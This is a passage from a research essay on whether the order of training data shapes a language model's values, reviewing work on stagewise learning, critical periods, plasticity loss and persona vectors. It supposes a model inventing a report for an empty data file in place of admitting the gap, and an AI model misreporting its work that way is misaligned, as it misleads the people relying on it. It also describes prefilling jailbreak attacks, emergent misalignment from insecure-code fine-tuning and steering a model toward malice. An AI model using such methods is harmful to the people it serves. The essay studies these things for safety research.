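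Suppose the loss near the solution depends on a single weight and equals *w*². It stays below ε when *w* is between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), and λ is the exponent, ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is ¼. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first range shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient works like a count of the weights a solution needs, in which weights that need only rough precision count for less. It doesn't measure how steep the loss is, since a loss of 100*w*² also gives ½.

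Researchers can't calculate this volume for a real network, so they estimate λ by disturbing the weights. Starting from a checkpoint *w**, they take many small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. They then measure how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = *n*β · (average loss during the steps − loss at *w**),

where *n* is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the loss holds the weights in place against the noise. If the loss is *w*² and the pull towards the checkpoint is negligible, the noise gives *w* a variance of 1/(2*n*β). The average loss is then 1/(2*n*β), and the estimate is ½, as it should be.

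In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling, then checked whether the model's abilities changed in the same periods.

| Training steps | What the language model learned |
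|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention to the previous token, the first part of the circuit for continuing repeated sequences |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, which complete that circuit |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

In this model, later structure partly grew out of earlier structure. The parts of the network that would form the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before the model's predictions or attention measurably changed.

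They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a numerical task. The prompt contained example pairs that followed a linear rule, and the network had to apply the same rule to a new input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and predict the average answer. By step 40,000 it could work out the rule from the examples. From then until step 320,000, it continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimate of λ fell over the same period, so the network seemed to be getting simpler. A developer who tested a value only in familiar situations could miss a similar decline in unfamiliar ones.

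Other training runs of the same models went through similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues present their results as case studies and don't expect every transformer to follow the same course. λ changed at about the same time as the model's structure, but they leave open whether one causes the other. Their estimate of λ is also approximate, because the theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss and most checkpoints are not at one.

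The theory is also limited for the question of order because it predicts stages in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. For *n* examples, it favours the solution that minimises approximately *n*L + λ ln *n*, where L is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower value (569 against 628). With 100,000, the complex one does (49,230 against 50,115). The preference switches at about 9,100 examples.

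But a Bayesian learner multiplies together the probabilities of its examples, and the product is the same in any order. This theory can therefore explain why learning has stages without implying that reordering the data would change the final model. Any effect of order would have to come from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning.

### When the same example helps and then hurts

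If a network goes through stages, the effect of a training example may depend on when the network sees it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured this with influence, the change in the loss on one example when another counts slightly more in training. Their Bayesian version varies the network's weights around a checkpoint and tracks how the losses on the two examples change together. Making one example count more lowers the loss on the other if the two losses tend to rise and fall together, and raises it if they tend to move in opposite directions.

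During a transition, the weights are divided between an old solution and a new one. Let π be the probability of the new solution, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in loss on the two examples between the solutions. The transition then adds

π(1 − π) · Δ₁ · Δ₂

to the covariance of the losses, which measures how closely they move together. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely and only about 0.05 when one of them has a probability of 95%. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition. If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, the added term is negative, and an example that used to help can start to hurt.

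Lee and colleagues tested this on the kind of two-layer network that Saxe and colleagues had analysed. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, giving more weight to the dog helped it learn about the sparrow. Once it started to separate mammals from birds, the same change worsened its predictions for the sparrow. Presumably the network at first applied whatever it learned about dogs to all animals, which helped until it had to learn how a sparrow differs from a dog.

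The researchers checked the measure by retraining the network without particular examples. Leaving out an example for a short time affected the loss most at the predicted peak of the example's influence.

Similar changes appeared in Pythia language models. Very early in training, learning about opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but this relationship soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens in repeated sequences grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. In a separate experiment, giving repeated sequences more weight just as induction heads began to form made the heads appear sooner than adding the weight earlier did.

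Something similar might happen with values. Stories in which honest people are also kind could help a model learn to tell good conduct from bad, then hinder it when it has to learn that an honest answer can be unkind. This is only an analogy, since Lee and colleagues studied animals, brackets and repeated text. A change in an example's influence also doesn't have to produce a lasting order effect. For that, bad timing would have to push the network towards a different final solution. In the two-layer network, a badly timed example can slow learning, but the data as a whole still determine the final solution. The experiment with induction heads likewise concerned how soon they formed.

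### Sudden reversals during pretraining

In all of these small networks, a new stage mostly replaces or extends the one before, but large language models can also return to an earlier stage. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of models from two open families, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). In their tests, following a superficial pattern leads to a wrong answer.

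In one test, the prompt contains several solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

The same kind of reversal appeared in other tests. One used false statements that sound true, such as that the North Star is the brightest star in the night sky, along with true statements that sound false. Another used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The strength of this effect also rose and fell from checkpoint to checkpoint. How the same narrow fine-tuning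 changed a model's wider behaviour therefore depended on when in pretraining the checkpoint was saved.

A swing from 81% to 0% and back could easily be an artefact, and Wen and colleagues tried to rule out several explanations.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's performance is unstable in general | Ten ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and classification | Accuracy changed smoothly |
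| A small change in probability flips many answers at once | Comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong answers as well as accuracy | The swings remained |
| The model knows the answer but writes it in the wrong format | Comparing the probabilities of the two answers directly in most tests | The swings remained |
| The weights jump around with every update | One extra training step from a checkpoint, even with a large step size | Almost no change |
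| The swings are noise around a stable average | Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints | The swings became smaller but did not disappear |

These checks make a measurement error unlikely. The fourth is the weakest because it rules out only very rapid fluctuations. A single step covers a tiny fraction of the 20 billion tokens between two of the checkpoints.

Each checkpoint's behaviour varied by task, rather than the whole model switching between a careful mode and a superficial one. When the researchers swapped the labels in classification tasks, so that positive reviews counted as negative and vice versa, a checkpoint's success on film reviews had almost no correlation with its success on news topics (below 0.1). The correlation between two collections of film reviews was only 0.43. Results were strongly correlated only for different wordings of the same reviews. If value-related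 behaviour varies in a similar way, a checkpoint could be honest about missing data but unreliable about its own mistakes.

Wen and colleagues attribute the reversals to competition between circuits for limited capacity. A model learns shallow circuits early, such as one that continues a sequence, and later develops circuits that solve the task properly. Both remain, and the text the model has seen most recently determines which one prevails. Larger models have more room for both and generalized more often, but they showed the same reversals on harder tasks. The researchers inferred the competition mainly from the models' answers and did not trace the circuits, so the explanation is less certain than the reversals.

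They did test the part about recent data, by continuing to pretrain a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model on three different selections of text. With randomly chosen text, its performance on the arithmetic test kept swinging. Text from periods when the model had moved towards the correct answers kept it on the correct answers, and text from periods when it had moved the other way kept it on the superficial pattern. This was a small experiment with one test, but changing the data produced the predicted result in both directions.

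In the original pretraining runs, the text was in random order, so no period differed systematically from the others. Chance differences in the text were apparently enough to reverse the model's behaviour. This resembles a recency effect, but a more complicated one than in the single-weight example, because the recent text seems to determine which existing circuits the model uses.

The difference between two checkpoints can also persist through post-training. Wen and colleagues chose a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens into pretraining that did well on their tests, and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. They fine-tuned both on the same 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples. They then tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint resisted these attacks much better than the later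 one, and it also did better than the models from the end of pretraining and the end of midtraining. When they instead fine-tuned the two checkpoints on mathematics, the earlier one improved more on science questions.

These results suggest that a model's state at the end of pretraining can affect how well safety training carries over to new situations. But they don't isolate the effect of order, since the later checkpoint had also seen 400 billion more tokens. The researchers picked the two checkpoints because they differed so much, so the gap between typical checkpoints is probably smaller. Commercial post-training is also heavier than the fine-tuning used here, and may reduce the gap further.

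### Surviving without being in control

Early structure seems to last longer in language models than in the networks that learned modular addition. The Olmo 3 model continued the sequence of answers after more than two trillion tokens of training, so it could still use the shallow habit. It also recovered its arithmetic within 20 billion tokens, which would be surprisingly fast if it had to relearn the method from scratch, so the model most likely had both ways of answering throughout.

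A possible reason is that shallow patterns remain useful in ordinary text. Continuing a sequence is correct in a numbered list, and most statements that sound true are true. Training doesn't push a network to remove a circuit that still lowers the loss on much of the data, even if that circuit gives the wrong answer on a researcher's test. Memorized answers, by contrast, stop helping once a network can add modulo 113, and then only make its weights larger.

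This supports the third premise only in a weak form. An early circuit can last until the end of pretraining, but it doesn't necessarily determine the model's choices just because it formed first. If honesty works the same way, a model trained on its honesty texts at the start could retain what it learned and still invent figures for an empty data file, because the most recent training text had strengthened the habit of producing a complete report.

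## Whether later training can undo what was learned early

In the experiments on grokking and on reversals during pretraining, the training data stayed much the same. Post-training changes the data on purpose, and the third premise holds only if early structure survives that change. Much of the research on this question uses tasks unrelated to values, such as recognizing images, learning languages or predicting text about music.

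### Blurred images and critical periods

A kitten that has one eye covered early in life can permanently lose sight in that eye. Children with cataracts may still see poorly after surgery, especially if the cataracts appeared early and lasted a long time. Biologists call this vulnerable stage a critical period, and usually attribute it to chemical changes that make the brain less adaptable with age. Artificial networks have no such chemistry, but *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) found that they have critical periods too.

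In one experiment, a network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes. It first trained on blurred images, made by shrinking each photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. It then trained on sharp images for 160 epochs, as many as a control network that had never seen blurred ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times the control's error rate.

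The researchers blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different points, to find out when the networks were most vulnerable. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, while the networks were still improving quickly. Later blur had little or no effect. This is close to an order effect, because the blur always lasted equally long and only its timing differed.

Not every early disturbance caused lasting damage.

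| Disturbance early in training | Lasting damage |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Severe |
| Random noise in place of images | Milder |
| Images upside down | Almost none |
| Labels swapped between classes | Almost none |

A network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that there is no fine detail to look for, whereas noise teaches it nothing about photographs. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures, so the network can keep its early layers and adjust the later ones. Honesty is a high-level concept, so misleading early lessons about it may be more like swapped labels, which later training easily corrected, than like blurred images.

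When Achille and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the critical period lasted longer but otherwise looked similar to the one they found when the rate fell by 3% per epoch. The falling rate could have caused some of the damage, because after 60 epochs of blur it had cut the network's steps to 16% of their original size. The researchers also found critical periods in other kinds of network, and the damage was greater in deeper networks.

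The researchers explain this using Fisher information, *F*, which measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on a weight. If the weight changes by a small amount δ, the predictions shift roughly in proportion to *F*δ². The total Fisher information across the weights rose steeply early in training and then fell, although accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. In a normal network, most of the information ended up in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, most of it was in the top layers, and it stayed there after training switched to sharp images. If the blur ended sooner, the information could still move back to the middle layers. The researchers call this ability to redistribute information "information plasticity".

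The change across layers is better evidence for this explanation than the fall in total Fisher information. Fisher information also drops when a network becomes more confident, so the total could fall without the connections becoming harder to change. For a classifier with a single weight and two classes, it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability given to one of the classes. That product falls from 0.25 when *p* is 50% to about 0.02 when *p* is 98%.

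Achille and colleagues found that the damage outlasts 160 epochs of ordinary training. They conclude that no amount of additional training can repair it, but their experiments do not support a claim that broad. They did not try methods designed to repair the damage, so they did not show that early training had made the outcome permanent.

### How a head start becomes permanent

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. One of these networks adds the outputs of two separate pathways, which represent two eyes. Each pathway works like Saxe and colleagues' network, but both learn from the same remaining error. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of a pattern of strength *s* that the pathways have learned. If each pathway has two layers,

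τ · d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a* − *b*) and τ · d*b*/d*t* = 2*b*(*s* − *a* − *b*).

Suppose *s* is 1 and both pathways start at 0.01. They grow together, and each learns half of the pattern. Now suppose the second pathway can't learn until the first has reached 0.9, when only 0.09 of the pattern is left to learn. Both pathways then grow at the same percentage rate, so the first stays 90 times as strong, and they end at about 0.989 and 0.011. Blocking the second pathway after each had learned its half would change nothing, because there would be no error left. With more than two layers, the stronger pathway also grows at a higher percentage rate, so a smaller head start produces the same imbalance.

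In the simulations, blocking one pathway early in training left all the patterns in the other, while a block in the middle of training affected only patterns the network had not yet learned. When the researchers also prevented the unblocked pathway from learning one pattern, the blocked pathway later learned that pattern and no others. Similarly, in earlier animal experiments, if part of the open eye's retina was damaged, the covered eye later learned to see in the corresponding area.

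However, all these networks gave the same answers in the end. The block changed only which pathway stored a pattern. To study generalization, Kleinman and colleagues gave linear networks a different task, filling in the missing numbers in a 100-by-100 table. The networks first trained on a table built from ten independent patterns, then for 30,000 epochs on another table built from five. They saw 2,000 of the 10,000 entries.

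Three-layer networks that trained too long on the first table kept too many patterns and predicted the second table's missing entries less accurately. This did not happen to networks that switched to the second table early enough, or to those whose first table had only two patterns. When the networks were given 3,000 or 4,000 entries, even long training on the first table had no lasting effect.

The amount of data matters because a table of this size takes 975 independent numbers to describe if it has five patterns and 1,900 if it has ten. So 2,000 entries barely rule out a ten-pattern solution, while 4,000 rule it out easily. Early training mattered when the later data could be explained in more than one way. The data used to train values may often be ambiguous in this way. As in the earlier example with tone and facts, the remedy would be examples in which the possible motives lead to different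 behavior.

### Learning a second language

People who start learning a second language after childhood usually learn it less well than those who start young. They also rarely forget their first language completely, even if they stop using it. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models show either effect.

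They trained two kinds of small model, with 125 and 137 million parameters, on 600 million tokens in each of two languages, making six passes through the text. Some models alternated between English and either German or Finnish from the start. Others learned German or Finnish first and then switched to English. The models that started English early learned it no better than those that started late, and often slightly worse, whereas a critical period would have given the early starters an advantage.

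Models that learned English first and then switched languages soon forgot almost everything they had learned about English. When the other languages came first, models still lost much of what they had learned about the first language, even after 48 passes through it instead of six, though the researchers ran this longer experiment only once per condition. Continuing to mix in text from the first language prevented such a large loss.

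The models behaved more like people only when the researchers deliberately made them less adaptable. They added a penalty for changing weights that were important for the first language, a method called elastic weight consolidation:

total loss = loss on the second language + λ · penalty.

With a larger λ, the models kept more of the first language and learned less of the second. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, have begun to study how this method affects a model's internal representations, but their results are preliminary because they ran each condition only once.

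Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found critical periods because they used tiny networks, whereas modern language models have spare capacity. The type of early training probably matters too, because a first language helps a network learn a second, while blurred images prepare it poorly for sharp ones.

For the third premise, the loss of the first language is the more important result. The models saw the same amount of text in both languages, and learning English first did not keep them from losing it. However, this is a severe test, because nothing in the second stage trained the models to keep using English. Ordinary post-training usually still draws on much of what a model learned in pretraining. A model can also lose a behaviour without losing the underlying representation, as the fine-tuning experiments with an artificial grammar showed.

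### When earlier training makes new learning harder

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it becomes worse at learning from new data. This differs from forgetting, where it loses what it learned before. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also distinguishes loss of plasticity from the critical periods in linear networks, where one half of the network has a temporary defect and the other half compensates. A network that has lost plasticity learns less well even though all of it is free to change.

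Late value training could fail for this reason even if the early training contained nothing wrong. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained some image classifiers on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it, and others on the whole dataset from the start. Both groups learned their training images equally well, but those that started with half the data usually did worse on new images. The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet with the Adam optimizer.

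| Dataset | Whole dataset from the start | Half first, then all |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (more categories) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

A few epochs on the first half were enough to cause damage. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but the final weights of those networks correlated little with their weights from the first stage. The networks had apparently lost what they learned there, and they took as long to train as new ones. Ash and Adams got better results by multiplying every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adding a little random noise before the second stage. This closed the gap efficiently and still let the networks benefit from their earlier training, so the early stage had not fixed the result.

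Language models usually benefit from earlier training. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on Python code. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining helped about as much as having 1,000 times more Python data. But with more than 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch. In this range, small pretrained models could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough to bring them close to their best performance. The researchers call this ossification, and they note that better settings might have fixed the problem and that large models might behave differently.

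Later work found smaller effects in larger models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning. They did not find this drop in OLMo-7B, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

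Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Smaller changes to the weights did less harm but also limited what the model could learn. This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if early structure resisted change.

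*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) measured plasticity over much longer sequences of tasks. The researchers trained models on a cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly it improved. The earlier languages helped at first, but eventually every model became slower to learn. The smallest models got worse from the second cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh. The changes were mostly small, and the largest model, with 314 million parameters, at first improved by over 1.5%.

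The researchers fitted a formula to the point where learning began to get worse:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · *P*^0.8269,

where *P* is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token tasks. It predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for 7 billion, which roughly fits the OLMo results. Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, so by this estimate it would not have reached that point. These figures extrapolate well beyond the models tested, though, and the formula comes from training in which the language changed abruptly. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of languages also lost plasticity, but the largest of the three did so more slowly.

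Developers may be able to limit the problem by using stronger weight decay during pretraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that this helped models improve more from fine-tuning. A model could look worse at the end of pretraining and still do better after further training. Nothing in this research suggests that a large model becomes unable to learn a value late in training, though it may learn it somewhat less efficiently.

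### Seeing the later data during pretraining

Early training might make particular skills last longer, even if it rarely prevents new learning. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then post-trained it on a smaller collection, such as text about music, until it stopped improving. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry, and checked how well it still predicted text about music.

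In the main experiment, they also varied how much of the music data they mixed into pretraining, from none to all in steps of a quarter. Immediately after post-training, this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music text. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, models that had seen more music data in pretraining kept more of this ability, whether the music collection had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens.

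The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which each model saw the music data exactly once. They varied how much of it came in pretraining and how much in post-training. Keeping all of it for post-training gave the best performance immediately afterwards. Moving more of it into pretraining lowered that initial performance but improved performance after the chemistry stage.

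Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. They also report that retention improved consistently as more data moved into pretraining, so the best split seems to be a compromise between learning the skill well and keeping it. Placement affected retention even though the amount of music data was the same.

The researchers tried four combinations of post-training and fine-tuning data with many settings, and early exposure improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one in every combination. Most of the results also held for models with 1 billion parameters. The exception was FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, where early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off. It did help with Tulu 3, a more modern collection that includes conversations, code and safety data.

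In the smaller models, mixing 1% general web text into post-training added to the benefit, as did switching off random units during post-training. At 1 billion parameters, the web text did little to preserve the post-trained skill, but switching off units still helped.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, which other researchers had trained. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting its earlier training examples. It forgot examples less if the base model had already predicted them well. Even among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, it forgot these familiar ones about a quarter as much as the others. This fits the main result, but the researchers could not vary what the base model had seen, so familiar examples may have been easier to retain for some other reason.

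"Early exposure" here means that the music data appeared throughout pretraining, including the final part. The experiments compare exposure spread over pretraining with exposure concentrated in post-training, so they don't show that the first few billion tokens matter more than later ones. Experiments that take models given values from the first token and train them further have the same limitation.

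Feng and colleagues showed their models the music data at most once during pretraining. A developer with a much smaller collection might have to repeat it many times to make it a noticeable share of the text, and the model could then start to memorize it. With very little data, it may be better to add it late in pretraining. The experiments measured how well models predicted text, so they don't show whether a disposition to act honestly would last in the same way.

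### Why early exposure might protect a skill

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network like the one Saxe and colleagues studied. The network learns three tasks in succession, which stand for pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning. The tasks share many features, which need no adjustment. Two other kinds of feature matter for forgetting.

The first kind of feature, called contested, is active in all three tasks but needs a different strength in post-training. Suppose its strength should be 1 for web text and chemistry, and 3 for music. The second kind, called specialized, occurs only in the music data. Suppose its strength there is 0.8.

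1. **Pretraining.** Web text never activates the specialized feature, so a network trained only on web text cannot learn it. If a share α of the data is about music, the feature has an effective strength of 0.8α, and the network can learn it if pretraining lasts long enough.
2. **Post-training.** Gradient descent changes a feature in proportion to how much of it the network already has, so a feature at exactly zero stays there. Without early exposure, the network can improve on music only by raising the contested feature from 1 to 3. With early exposure, it can also use the specialized feature.
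3. **Fine-tuning on chemistry.** The contested feature returns to 1, which raises the squared error on music by (3 − 1)² = 4. The specialized feature never occurs in the chemistry data, so it gets no gradient and doesn't change.

A skill stored in specialized features can therefore survive fine-tuning that erases a skill stored in contested features. This may also explain why a test after post-training can be misleading, since a network could perform similarly using either kind of feature.

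The formal proof is less convincing than this explanation because two of its assumptions contradict each other. One is that the network with early exposure learns the specialized feature before the contested one, so 0.8α must exceed the contested feature's average strength in the mixed data. In the example, that average is at least 1. The other assumption limits the specialized feature's strength to less than 1 (half the difference between 1 and 3), so it can never be strong enough. The same conflict arises with any other numbers. The third step doesn't depend on these assumptions, because a feature that never occurs in the later data gets no gradient.

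The second step also depends on the specialized feature being exactly zero. In a real network it would more likely start close to zero, and long post-training could still build it. So even if the explanation is right, a developer who skipped early exposure might make up for it later.

This kind of protection would probably work less well for honesty than it did for music. Ordinary web text contains many examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, so a model will already have features for honesty, and almost any later training could activate and change them. A feature specific to one developer's rules, such as a rule about when an assistant should admit that a data file is empty, might be easier to isolate.

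### Drifting back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a tendency they call elasticity. When they fine-tuned models towards some behaviour and then in the opposite direction, the models moved quickly back towards their pretrained behaviour, then slowed sharply once they were close to it. Models given more of the first fine-tuning returned faster, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

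This looks like early learning reasserting itself, but the researchers' theory is about the amount of data. It treats a language model as a program that compresses several datasets at once with limited capacity. Such a program does best overall if it gives priority to the largest dataset. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, the effect on each original dataset is roughly inversely proportional to its size:

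|*D*ᵢ| · Δᵢ ≈ the same value for every dataset,

where |*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i* and Δᵢ is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs connected in a row, where the same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. Olmo 3 7B had about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training. By this formula, a small disturbance would affect its fit to the post-training data about 130 times as much.

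The formula doesn't include the order of the datasets. If a developer could do the small post-training stage before the large pretraining stage, the theory would still predict that the model returns to the behaviour in the larger dataset. In ordinary training, the larger dataset also comes first, so a return to pretrained behaviour could be due to either size or order. The language experiments separated the two by using the same amount of text for both languages, and the later language almost completely replaced the earlier one.

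## When value-related concepts form during training

The fourth premise, which is about values, holds only if value-related concepts form at some identifiable point in training and those that form early influence what the finished model chooses.

### Extracting a persona vector from a half-trained model

The most direct evidence on timing comes from persona vectors, the directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits such as "evil". Researchers usually extract them by telling a chat model to show a trait. A model early in pretraining doesn't follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, gave it text to continue instead.

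1. They wrote five pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex, who is malicious in one description and kind in the other. After each description came the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and the model continued the text.
2. A second language model scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the trait. The researchers kept only coherent continuations that matched the description.
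3. They subtracted the model's average activity over the kind continuations from its average over the malicious ones, at one layer, to get the vector *v*.

To steer a model, they added this vector to its activity *h* at the same layer while it wrote:

*h* ← *h* + *c* · *μ* · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, and *μ* is the average length of the activity at that layer in the model being steered. With *c* = 0.5, the value they used for "evil", the push is half as long as the activity itself. The size of the activity changes a lot during pretraining, so without *μ* the same setting would be a strong push at one checkpoint and a weak one at another. They then compared the trait scores of steered and unsteered continuations in 20 new situations, without any description of Alex's character.

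### Usable vectors within 0.22% of pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), where sycophantic means telling people what they want to hear. The first usable steering vectors appeared at 13 billion tokens, 0.22% of the way through pretraining. At 21 billion tokens, the model completed a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors. It made a bland remark about production when unsteered, but when steered it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them.

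Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the trait scores, and neither did vectors made from the same continuations with the labels "malicious" and "kind" shuffled. The real vectors had three to ten times as much effect, so the result isn't just a side effect of disturbing the model.

The traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached its full effect almost as soon as the researchers could extract it, while the one for humour still had only a weak effect at the end of pretraining. They suggest that malice is simple and common in online text, whereas humour needs language skills that the model is still acquiring.

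These dates are upper bounds. A usable vector at 13 billion tokens shows that the model represented the trait by then, but it may have done so earlier, when it couldn't yet write the coherent text that the method needs. Some of the difference between evil and humour may also come from how hard each is to write. A developer who wanted to teach a model like this one something before it has a concept of malice would still have to do so within the first 0.22% of pretraining.

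Linear probes don't need the model to write anything, so they can detect a concept earlier in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 early checkpoints of a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B, with pairs of similar sentences.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Example | First detected |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | Step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) |
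| Positive and negative words | "excellent" or "terrible" food | Step 2,000 (4 billion) |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | Lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | Step 5,000 (11 billion) |
| Correct and incorrect grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | Step 6,000 (13 billion) |

Depending on the test, the model had acquired moral concepts after 2 billion or 11 billion tokens. The later figure is probably closer to what matters for values, since whether a sentence describes honesty or cruelty usually depends on more than one word. But even the sentences about lying contain single-word clues, and a simple word count could classify 63% of them correctly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also trained probes on some kinds of sentence and tested them on another kind that shared almost none of the contrasting words. The probes still worked, which is better evidence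 of a general moral concept than the token count at which probes first detected one.

Probes can also stay equally accurate when later training changes how robustly a model represents a concept. When Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned a model on moral stories, on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated text, the best probe's accuracy was 74% or 75% in every case. But after training on the bare statements, it took less random noise in the model's activity to make the probes fail.

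### How long the early directions last

Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, but later ones generally worked better. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* compares each vector with the one from the end of pretraining, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity started at about 0.3 and rose steadily.

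A cosine similarity of 0.3 means the early and final vectors are about 73° apart, so they point in mostly different directions. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so 0.3 is far more than chance would produce. Pushing the model's activity along the early vector moves it 30% as far in the final direction as an equal push along the final vector, which may be enough to bring out the trait.

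There is also no single correct direction to compare with. The researchers extracted "evil" in two other ways, from dialogues and from short stories. Any two of the three vectors had a similarity below 0.5, yet steering with each one made the model's text more malicious in all three formats, except for one combination where the effect was too small to be clear. On average, steering raised the evil score from 1.6 to between 11 and 14 out of 100, a consistent but modest effect.

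Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. They could extract vectors from the earliest available checkpoint, but it came after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to confirm the timing in Olmo. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still steered the chat version of Apertus. Vectors for evil from before 13 trillion of the roughly 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it. Evil formed fastest in Olmo, but its early vectors carried over worst in Apertus, so persistence may depend on the model as well as the trait.

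### Why a lasting direction doesn't show an early decision

Suppose a model has to choose between admitting that a data file is empty and inventing a report. It has one feature for honesty, with an activity of 2 in this situation, and another for completing the task, with an activity of 3. The probability that it admits the problem is

1/(1 + e^(−(2*α* − 3*β*))),

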